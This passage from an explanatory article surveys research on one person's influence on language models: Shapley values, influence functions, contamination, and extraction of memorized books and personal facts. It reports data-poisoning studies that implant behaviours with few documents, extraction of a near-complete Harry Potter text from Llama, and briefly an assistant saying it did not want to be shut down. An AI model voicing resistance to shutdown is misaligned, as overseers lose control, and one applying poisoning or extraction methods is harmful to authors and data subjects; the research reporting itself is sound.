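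Suppose a model can answer six more test questions if its training data explains a certain rare disease. Anna wrote a complete explanation. Ben described only the symptoms and Clara only the treatment, but their two texts together are as good as Anna's. If Anna's text is removed, Ben's and Clara's remain, and if Ben's or Clara's is removed, Anna's remains. The model still answers all six questions in each case, so each person's leave-one-out effect is zero.

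The three can add their texts in six orders:

| Order | Anna adds | Ben adds | Clara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Clara | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna, Clara, Ben | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Anna, Clara | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Clara, Anna | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Clara, Anna, Ben | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clara, Ben, Anna | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Anna's share is four questions, and Ben's and Clara's are one each. The shares add up to six, the total gain, as Shapley values always do. They also reflect that Anna's text is useful by itself, while Ben's and Clara's are useful only together.

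If 150 million people contributed equally to a drop in loss of a little more than 8, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.00000005. That is more than 300 times the leave-one-out effect but still far too small to notice.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires measuring the model's performance with every possible group of contributors, eight groups for three people and more than a million for 20, so researchers use approximations. The result also depends on a choice about fairness that mathematics can't settle. Vincent mentions variants that give more weight to small groups or to large ones. A person's share can also fall without any change in their own data. If a stranger copied Anna's explanation onto another website, her share would shrink, even though the model would be just as good and her text just as informative.

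Dividing the credit this way makes sense for deciding payment, but it doesn't measure whether one person's text is necessary, as the leave-one-out effect does. A developer can do without Anna's text, whatever her Shapley value, but would lose the six questions by removing all three texts.

### When the test is about the book itself

Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that depend on any one book. Jia and Nagaraj, two economists at Berkeley, instead tested models on passages from particular books. They picked up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3. Each passage contained exactly one name, which they hid, and the model had to fill it in without the book's title. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for example, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover". People score 0% on similar tests.

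Directly comparing books inside and outside Books3 could mislead, because a popular novel may be more likely both to be in the collection and to appear in reviews and quotations across the web. To avoid this problem, Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication as what economists call an instrumental variable. Books3 contains many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, apparently because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. If models perform better on books from the well-covered years, and the year affects performance only by changing a book's chance of being in Books3, then the advantage must come from Books3.

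By this method, having a book in Books3 raised the share of correct names by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Both models got only about 11 or 12% of names right on average, so these are relative increases of 23% and 21%. The relative increase was between 7 and 9% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no effect. The effect was larger for less popular books, probably because fewer other texts quote or summarize them.

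Jia and Nagaraj write that they can "refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect". Two or three more names in a hundred is a modest effect, but a test can detect it across thousands of books. The evidence is indirect, however, because Meta is the only company among those whose models they tested that has confirmed using Books3. The assumption about publication years is also open to doubt. Training data that ends in 2021 can't include a book from 2022 or any reviews or summaries of it, so some of the apparent effect of Books3 could come from the missing reviews and summaries. The researchers still found an effect after controlling for each book's popularity on the review site Goodreads, but this does not fully solve the problem, because later reviews also count toward popularity.

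The law professor Matthew Sag objects to the word "performance". In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025), he notes that other researchers had already used the same test to show which books a model has memorized. A model that can fill in "Grover" is not necessarily better at translating, summarizing or following instructions. Sag accepts that the study found a measurable trace of Books3, and that models that predict the next token better are probably more useful in general. But he thinks the test reveals "almost nothing" about the abilities people use these models for, and worries that courts and lawmakers will read the headline figure and miss the caveats.

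Sag is right on this point, and his objection also resolves the apparent contradiction with Meta's expert. A book can change general benchmark scores by less than 0.06% and still make a model noticeably better at recalling that book. Benchmarks are more relevant to a developer's claim that it needs the data, while recall is more relevant to a person who wants to know what the model has learned from their writing. Recall covers only one of the ways data can change particular answers, however.

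### One copy of a test

The same distinction is clearer in a controlled experiment, where the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems and their solutions. Developers call this contamination, because a model that has seen the test during training can score well without being good at mathematics. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and their training data included from zero to 3,162 copies of the benchmark.

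The researchers fitted a scaling law for the loss on the MATH solutions, this time using computation instead of the number of tokens. For models that had never seen the test, they estimated that the loss would not fall below 3.594 even with unlimited computation. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models got below that limit. So, according to the formula, one copy improved prediction of this particular text more than any amount of extra training on other text could.

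That limit is itself extrapolated from models of five sizes, with only one training run for each combination of size and number of copies, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to training randomness. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, however, because the loss kept falling as the number of copies rose. With 316 copies, the estimated limit was only 0.0347.

The scores changed much less. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than models without contamination, and the scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. Judging by the scores alone, a developer would have concluded that one copy made no difference, although it had already changed how well the model predicted the solutions. Reproducing a long solution word by word is also easily disrupted. A model that has seen 1,000 copies may reproduce solutions when it always picks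 the most probable next token, but when it picked tokens more randomly, its score fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models that had never seen the test.

The models also did not learn any mathematics from the copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the advantage disappeared at every level of contamination. The largest model solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, even after training on 3,162 copies of the originals.

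Even a single copy of MATH is a large amount of data compared with one person's writing. It contains about 1.4 million tokens, or roughly one in every 4,900 used to train the largest model, while the person with 100,000 tokens in a training set of 15 trillion supplies one in 150 million. The effect also weakened when the researchers continued training on fresh web text. For models with 93 million parameters trained on more than one copy, the loss on the test rose again during this further training.

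## Can one person's data change particular answers?

A model's general performance can stay the same while one of its answers changes a lot, as Knolle and colleagues found for some patients in their hospital experiment. That experiment took hundreds of training runs, and a language model can give an unlimited number of answers. Researchers therefore use influence estimates, which approximate the leave-one-out effect on a particular output without full retraining.

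Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, for datasets with as few as 24 entries. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

### From one example's weight to one answer

Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest possible average loss on n examples. Instead of deleting an example z outright, Koh and Liang add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

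average loss + ε × loss on z

With ε = 0, this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/n, the new term exactly cancels z's share of the average, as if z had never been in the data. The derivation works out how the best parameters move when ε changes very slightly, and then extends that movement in a straight line to −1/n. It uses three quantities:

- g_z is the gradient of z, a list with one slope for every parameter. Each slope shows how fast the loss on z would rise if that parameter increased a little.
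- g_test is the same kind of list for the answer in question.
- H is the curvature matrix, a table with a row and a column for every parameter. It shows how much the slopes of the average loss change when the parameters move. High curvature is like a narrow valley, where a small step sideways already leads steeply uphill.

At the lowest point, all the slopes of the average loss are zero. The new term adds ε × g_z to them, so the lowest point moves. A small shift of the parameters changes the slopes of the average loss by H × shift, and at the new lowest point the two changes must cancel:

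H × shift + ε × g_z ≈ 0, so shift ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g_z

H⁻¹, the inverse of H, turns a push into a movement, which is short in a narrow valley and long in a flat one. Setting ε to −1/n gives the shift from removing z. Multiplying each part of that shift by the matching slope in g_test, and adding up the results, gives the change in the answer:

change in the loss on the answer when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z

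A positive result means the answer gets worse without z. The formula also works for a simple average, which is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to everyone's values. For the million incomes in the earlier example, it gives almost exactly the ten cents found by direct calculation.

### When the 1/n cancels

The factor 1/n expresses the assumption that one person's contribution shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. If everything else in the formula stays the same size, ten times as much data means a tenth of the effect. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 1,000 tokens, n is 15 billion.

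For unusual examples, the rest of the formula can grow as fast as 1/n shrinks. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to the hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. After the researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, the model made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these predictions, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

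The curvature explains why. The model describes a patient with 127 numbers, one of which marks whether the patient is a child, and only the four children provide any evidence about the parameter for that number. H is an average over all 20,000 patients, so if each child adds a curvature of 1, the average for this parameter is 4/20,000. Its inverse is 5,000, and multiplying by 1/n gives 1/4. Adding a million adults would leave the result at 1/4, just as ten million people with other names leave a rare surname's entry unchanged. (This is simplified, because H also links the parameters to each other.)

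Nobody could have seen this by looking at the parameters, because fourteen other inputs had larger weights than the one for being a child.

The formula is also least accurate for such people, because it estimates the effect of removing a person by scaling up the effect of a tiny change in that person's weight. For an average over k people, the estimate is (k − 1)/k of the true effect, so it is nearly exact for 1,000 people but half the true size for two. For a single person, the model already fits that person's value perfectly, so g_z is zero. The estimate is then also zero, even though removing the person would leave the model with no information. A low influence estimate can therefore mean either that a person's data hardly matters or that the model has fitted it perfectly.

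### What replaces the formula in large networks

The derivation assumes that training ends at a single lowest point. In a large neural network, many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before reaching any lowest point. As a result, the ground is completely flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and it may curve downward in others.

H is also very large. For a model with one billion parameters, it has a billion times a billion entries, which would need about four million terabytes of storage. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

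Because H is so large, researchers avoid writing it out in full. They need only the product of H⁻¹ and g_test, which they can approximate step by step and then reuse for every training example. This can still take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a faster approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with much smaller tables. This let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

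Researchers deal with flat directions by adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This step, called damping, makes the calculation possible, but it can also bring back the assumption that one person's influence vanishes in a large dataset. For the four children, damping would change the factor 1/4 to 1/(4 + λn), where n is the number of patients. With 20,000 patients and λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small neural network, the factor is 1/204, so each child would look about 50 times less influential. With a million patients it would be about 1/10,000. An expert who reports that one person's influence is negligible should therefore also report the damping.

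With these changes, the calculation estimates something different. According to Grosse and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) traced most of the error to the lack of a single lowest point and to unfinished training. It proposed estimating what happens when someone adjusts the finished model to give z slightly more or less weight, with a penalty for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters far. The damped formula approximates the result of that adjustment, which can differ from the result of retraining without z. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the adjustment but left open how well the adjustment reflects real training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic, having proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the effect of an example's weight over a long training run,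 even without a single lowest point.

Grosse and colleagues estimated that a few passages had far more influence on an answer than most, but that the total influence was spread over many passages, so typical answers did not seem to come from memorizing a handful of texts. When an AI assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential passage for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew must leave the computer Hal behind. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

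A passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. If this holds for personal facts, a web page that names a person and then an illness would affect answers about that person's health more than a page that names the illness first. The researchers could search only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages with even more influence.

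### Do the estimates match real retraining?

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the effects of actually removing examples. For a simple model that recognized handwritten digits, the two matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. However, they measured each removal in the network by training the finished network for another 30,000 steps without the example, rather than retraining from scratch.

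Researchers now usually remove random groups of examples, retrain the model without each group, and check whether the estimated effects put the groups in the right order. They use groups because the effect of a single example is too hard to measure. *RL-IF* (2026), which studies programs that learn by trial and error, gives the extremely low signal-to-noise ratio of individual examples as the reason. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, tested groups in this way on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 400 random halves of 4,656 passages, 20 times for each half. EK-FAC's estimates, averaged over ten models, had a correlation of 0.46 with the results, which is clearly better than guessing but accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

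*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that got much better results by not assuming that training had reached a lowest point. The method works backward from the finished model's answer through the whole training run. At every step it calculates how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the parameters and, through them, the final answer. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in weight. The starting values and the order of the data stay fixed, so the method predicts what this particular training run would have produced with different data.

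When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of 1% of the data, the correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Earlier methods did no better than guessing in this test. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation for a smaller language model and a somewhat lower one for an image classifier.

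| Method | Model | Data removed | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Language model, 124 million parameters | 50% | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Language model, about 2 billion | 1% | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Language model, 92 million | 1% | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| Cheaper version of MAGIC | Language model, 92 million | 1% | 0.55 | Chen and colleagues |
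| MAGIC | Image classifier, 10 million | 1% | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
| MAGIC | Image classifier, 10 million | 5% | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |

The rows are not a fair comparison. Vary and colleagues removed half of the data and compared the estimates with averages over several random seeds, while the tests of MAGIC removed little data and kept the randomness fixed.

For each answer, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as the training itself. That is practical for an image classifier that trains in minutes, but for a large language model, investigating one sentence would take as much computation as several complete trainings. Chen and colleagues' faster version covers 500 answers with 100 backward passes, and the table shows how much accuracy it loses. MAGIC also needs a complete record of the training run, which usually only the developer has.

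All the language-model results in the table come from fine-tuning, in one case on only 2,048 passages. They don't show how well anyone could predict the effect of removing one person's posts from the trillions of tokens a model is first trained on. Random groups are also a poor stand-in for a person. The test works best if the effects of the examples add up, which they may not do when someone's posts repeat each other. MAGIC has the same weakness as the original formula, because it also starts from a tiny change in weight.

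Methods can also disagree about the same document. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares twelve methods on seven language models and finds that families of methods capture different notions of influence that only partly agree. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points to conflicting results on whether gradient-based methods beat BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Two experts could therefore each use an accepted method and disagree about whether a blog post influenced an answer.

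### Influence as a statistical test

Much of the disagreement comes from randomness in training. For example, Panda and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and swapped the order of just two images. The same image got a high influence score when the network saw it earlier and a much lower score when the network saw it later.

Their alternative is f-INE, the statistical test that compares models trained with and without a person's data. It measures influence by how well someone who sees one result, such as the loss on a particular answer, could guess whether the model was trained with that data. The guesser could wrongly conclude that the data was missing or that it was included. The easier it is to keep both errors rare, the more influential the data.

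Panda and colleagues express this as a single number, μ. The two groups are as hard to tell apart as two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centers are μ apart. If μ is 0, the data makes no detectable difference. If μ is 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the missing data in 26% of cases, and if μ is 3, in 91%. The sign of μ shows whether the data pushes the result up or down. One number is enough because training consists of many similar small steps, and the combined effect of many random steps approaches a bell curve.

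Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of trainings, so f-INE estimates it from one. At many points during training, it takes one random batch that includes the data in question and another that does not, and calculates how much each would push the model toward the answer. The score depends on how easily the two sets of numbers can be told apart. However, the model trains on the data throughout, so the method never tests a model trained without it. The theory linking single steps to the whole training also gives only an upper limit on μ.

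Panda and colleagues tested f-INE mainly by checking whether it could find examples they had planted. They mislabeled 20% of the digit images, and f-INE found more of the mislabeled ones than ordinary influence functions did, by about 4% on average. It did no better than TracIn, an older method that adds up the similarity of gradients over training.

The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They added 50 subtly negative instructions and answers about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset, and did the same for abortion. Negative answers to the test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. When f-INE ranked all the training examples by influence, more than 60% of the planted Biden examples were in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, and 20% expected by chance. Across three training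 runs, f-INE scores varied 64% less than LESS scores, relative to their size.

One planted example is a story in which Biden remembers a hard childhood in Scranton and "a certain cynicism" is mentioned only in passing. LESS compares the averages for batches with and without the example. These were close, and LESS did not rank the example among the most influential. f-INE compares all the values, not just the averages. It placed the example in the top 10% because the batches without it sometimes produced high values that never occurred in the batches with it.

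These results suggest that f-INE is more consistent than LESS, but a large minority of the planted examples fell outside the top fifth. An investigator can know that 50 examples together changed a model's answers without being able to identify every one of them.

### What can anyone claim about one released model?

People usually complain about a particular answer from a particular released model, which is the result of one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of any prediction about such a model into two parts. Better methods can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the random choices in training, and no method that uses only the data can remove it.

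Vary and colleagues compared the random variance between models trained on the same half of the data with the variance from choosing different halves. For an image classifier, the random variance was 3.43 times as large, so more than three quarters of the total did not depend on which 25,000 images the model saw. For GPT-2 small, the ratio was 0.39.

That result for language models concerns half of the data, which is far more than one person's. If the effects of the 4,656 passages simply add up, a typical passage changes the loss on an answer by about one twenty-first of the standard deviation between trainings. By the rule of thumb for detecting small effects, it would take about 7,300 trainings with the passage and as many without it to detect this reliably. An unusual passage with 20 times the typical effect would need only about 18 of each. A study could therefore be right that it found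 no effect for nearly everyone in a dataset, but that would be little evidence about the few people whose data matters most.

An average can also miss a change. In a small example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from one training run to the next. If a person's data has this kind of effect, a model trained without it might be far more likely to give an extreme answer in either direction.

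Even a well-measured effect doesn't show whether a person's data changed a single model's answer. Suppose 15% of models trained with the data give a certain false answer about the person, compared with 10% of models trained without it. If the data never prevents the false answer, a third of the models that give it would not have done so without the data. The released model may or may not be one of these. Under the same assumption, the data is more likely than not to have caused the released model's answer only if it more than doubles how often the answer appears.

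MAGIC avoids this problem by keeping the randomness fixed and estimating what the same run would have produced without the data. This fits a complaint about one model better, but it works only if small changes in the data lead to small, regular changes in the result. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures do not meet this condition and that developers have to adjust them first. Without that adjustment, removing almost any passage might change an answer, whatever the passage contains, so showing that the person's data made a difference would not distinguish it from unrelated text.

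### A few documents made for the purpose

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of documents was enough to implant a behavior in language models of different sizes, regardless of the documents' share of the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). A developer therefore can't conclude that someone's data has no effect on any answer just because it is a tiny share of the total.

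Deliberately made documents are not typical, though, because their makers design them to teach a model one specific thing that the rest of the data does not contradict. Koh and Liang had found something similar on a small scale with a classifier that told dogs from fish. By changing one of its 1,800 training images in a way that people could not see, they reversed its prediction for 57% of the test images it had classified correctly. But they calculated the change separately for each test image, and people's ordinary photos are not designed to change a model's predictions.

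Most people's posts cover many subjects and resemble what others write. Ordinary data is probably most like the planted documents when a few pages all make the same unusual claim about someone mentioned nowhere else.

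## Can a model reproduce what one person wrote?

A person's page can change a model's answers even if the model never reproduces a sentence from it. Extraction means recovering the text itself, word for word or nearly so. The EDPB's standard for anonymity and the Cologne court's view of harm both depend on how likely extraction is. Researchers can calculate that probability directly, at least for models with public parameters.

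### From token probabilities to whole passages

The standard test splits a passage from the training data in two. The tester gives the model the first part, the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the second part, the suffix. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the result is yes or no. But chatbots normally choose at random among the likely tokens, so the same prefix can lead to the suffix on one try and to something else on the next. Newer tests therefore calculate the probability that the model will produce the exact suffix.

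This doesn't require generating any text. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*, explains the calculation with a made-up example. Suppose that after "My favorite sandwich is", a model gives "peanut" a probability of 20%. With "peanut" added to the text, it gives "butter" 90%, then "and" 80%, then "jelly" 70%. The probability of the whole phrase is the product:

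0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10

The model would complete the sentence this way about one time in ten. The logarithm of the product, with the sign reversed, is the sum of the losses on the four tokens. A model with a very low loss on a passage, given the text before it, will therefore often reproduce that passage.

A model is likely to reproduce a long passage only if each token is nearly certain, because the token probabilities multiply. For a 50-token suffix to appear half the time, each token needs a probability of about 98.6% on average. At 90% per token, the suffix appears only about once in 200 tries.

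Repeated tries improve the odds. If a passage has probability p on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every try fails. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries.

| Average probability per token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
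|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 87% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 38% | 10⁻²¹ | about 3 × 10²¹ |

The tries can come from different people. If 3,000 chatbot users enter the same prefix and each has a 0.1% chance of seeing a given passage, at least one of them will probably see it.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to entire books. The researchers tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used for Llama. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular novels, obscure titles and books by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

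The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50 (the prefix). They call the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold its coverage.

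| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

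*Harry Potter* refers to the first novel in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. News reports usually give the figures for Llama 3.1 70B as 42% and 0.13%. Those come from the first version of the study, which included only 36 books when Understanding AI covered it. The current version gives 43.26% and 0.12%.

The 43% is the share of the novel in passages that the model would continue correctly at least half the time if given the 50 tokens before each suffix. It doesn't mean that a user who asks for the book will get 43% of it. Extracting a book this way would require already having a copy to supply the prefixes.

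For *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues had to supply hardly any of the text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a method that searches for the most probable continuation. After that, they added only a chapter heading wherever the model tried to stop. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers stress that this is an extreme case.

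In a novel of 500,000 characters, the 0.12% for *Sandman Slim* would be 600 characters, or about three suffixes. Some of that may not be Kadrey's writing, since the researchers could extract copyright notices from books whose actual text they could not extract.

Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% for random passages from the whole of Books3, even with a threshold as low as 0.1%. Yet the same model has memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could cite the average as proof that extraction is rare, and would be right for most books, but an author can learn almost nothing from it about one particular book.

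A low result for a book can also be misleading, because the result depends on how much text the tester supplies. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

In *Kadrey*, the evidence was that Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues also found very little memorization of most of these books, but they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized substantial parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Results for Coates's other books differed. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence in court, because a suffix of 50 tokens is usually shorter than 50 words. A model could reproduce hundreds of such passages without ever producing a longer one in a single answer.

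The researchers conclude that class actions are poorly suited to memorization claims, because a court can't infer what a model has memorized of one author's book from what it has memorized of another's.

### Memorized or merely predictable?

A model can sometimes complete a text it has never seen because the text is predictable. Cooper and colleagues checked for this by testing Llama on novels published in 2025, after it was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to their threshold of 0.1%.

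Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of check into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They argue that a high probability is evidence of memorization only if it is higher than the model's probability for comparable text from outside the training data. In an extreme example, a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization.

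The test ranks the passage in question among passages that the model can't have memorized:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the passage being tested, the p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A tester who accepts only p-values up to 1% will wrongly call an unseen passage memorized at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the tested passages are comparable to the 5,000 unseen ones, for example in subject, style and length.

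The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were too late to be in the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and had it generate the most probable continuation.

| Length of suffix | Passages from the training data reproduced exactly | False positive rate from unseen passages |
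|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With short suffixes, the model's extraction rate on text it had never seen was about a quarter of its apparent extraction rate on training text. With long suffixes, the apparent false positives all came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. The longer test therefore found fewer matches, but nearly all of them were real evidence.

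For books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared each one with a control, a later book by the same author published after Llama 3.1 was trained. For example, the control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed the control's quotations from older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and counted a passage in the earlier book as memorized if it scored higher than every remaining passage in the control.

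These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the earlier study's 0.1%. But a probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage is still an average of 38% per token, which is high for a novelist's exact choice of words. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage from a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold.

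Nobody could extract most of this text by querying the model. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone sending a thousand queries per second would need almost seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The researchers therefore call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it also appears within a realistic number of tries. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met this definition, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

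Which percentage matters depends on the legal question. If the dispute is over whether the model contains a copy of the book, the author would cite the 68.5%. If it is over what users are likely to get from the model, the 12.3% is much closer to the answer, though even that assumes an extraordinarily persistent user.

The 68.5% figure is also less certain than the Wikipedia results. It relies on a single control book, so the false positive rate is unknown. An author's later novel may also be less predictable than an earlier one for reasons unrelated to training. Still, when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times stricter, the figure fell only to 55.6%.

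A passage that fails the test may still be in the model, because another prefix or another method might bring it out.

### Facts about people

Most of what a model can disclose about a person is a short fact, such as a phone number, an employer or an illness, rather than a 50-token passage. A phone number is hard to guess, so a correct one can be stronger evidence of memorization than a much longer stretch of predictable prose.

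Researchers have extracted personal details from models, including ChatGPT. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes an earlier audit called ProPILE, which gave a model some of a person's details and tested whether it could supply another, such as an email address, a phone number or a family relation. ProPILE covered five kinds of data and one fairly small model. According to Staufer, most such studies measure how often a model leaks personal data overall, not what it reveals about a particular person.

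Staufer's test used 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half had a large presence on the web and half a small one. For each person, the test compared the true occupation, birthplace, language, gender or citizenship with 100 false alternatives, in eleven phrasings. A fact counted if the model scored the true answer higher than every alternative.

If a model rates "actor" as a likely job for everyone, ranking it first for a particular actor means little. Staufer therefore subtracted the score that each answer received for "this person" and corrected for the effect of similar-looking names, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe".

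Under a strict count that required consistency across phrasings, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters ranked the true answer first in 38.8% of cases for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones. When one successful phrasing was enough, the rate for the well-known group was over 80% for every kind of fact. A regulator might prefer the lenient count, because someone looking for information can rephrase the question.

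The results vary a lot between models. The Llama model failed on every fact for only three of the 100 lesser-known people, while Mistral-Small, which is three times as large, did so for 46. Staufer suggests that Mistral may have filtered its training data or removed duplicates.

These rates may be higher than the share of facts a model would reveal, because picking the truth from a list is easier than stating it unprompted. The test also has no control group of people absent from the training data, which *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* would require. A real name can suggest a nationality or a language more clearly than a scrambled one, so the correction may not remove every lucky guess. Even the lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, so the study can't show how models treat someone with no public profile.

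The personal data in a training set may not have been written by the person it concerns. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. They distinguish the data subject from the uploader, who may have posted the material without the subject's knowledge. They also note that a model doesn't necessarily leak what is in its training data.

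Someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an older dataset of the same type, and asked for them to be removed. According to Hong and colleagues, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for removing them.

If only a relative has written about a patient's illness, a model trained without the patient's own writing may still connect the patient's name with the illness.

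A model can also produce a correct fact that nobody wrote down. If every published address at a company has the form firstname.lastname, the model can construct the address of an employee whose address was never in the training data. Staufer summarizes earlier work in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender or income from Reddit posts in the prompt, with up to 85% accuracy. The models needed no training data about the people who wrote the posts. Leaving one person's data out of training would hardly affect this ability, because it comes from what millions of others have written.

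When a model has too little information, it may generate made-up details, as Pesch warned in criticizing the Cologne ruling. An extraction test won't detect these because there is no original to compare them with.

### Song lyrics in court

The Munich Regional Court has made the most detailed judicial findings on memorization so far, in its ruling of 11 November 2025 on GEMA's lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer.

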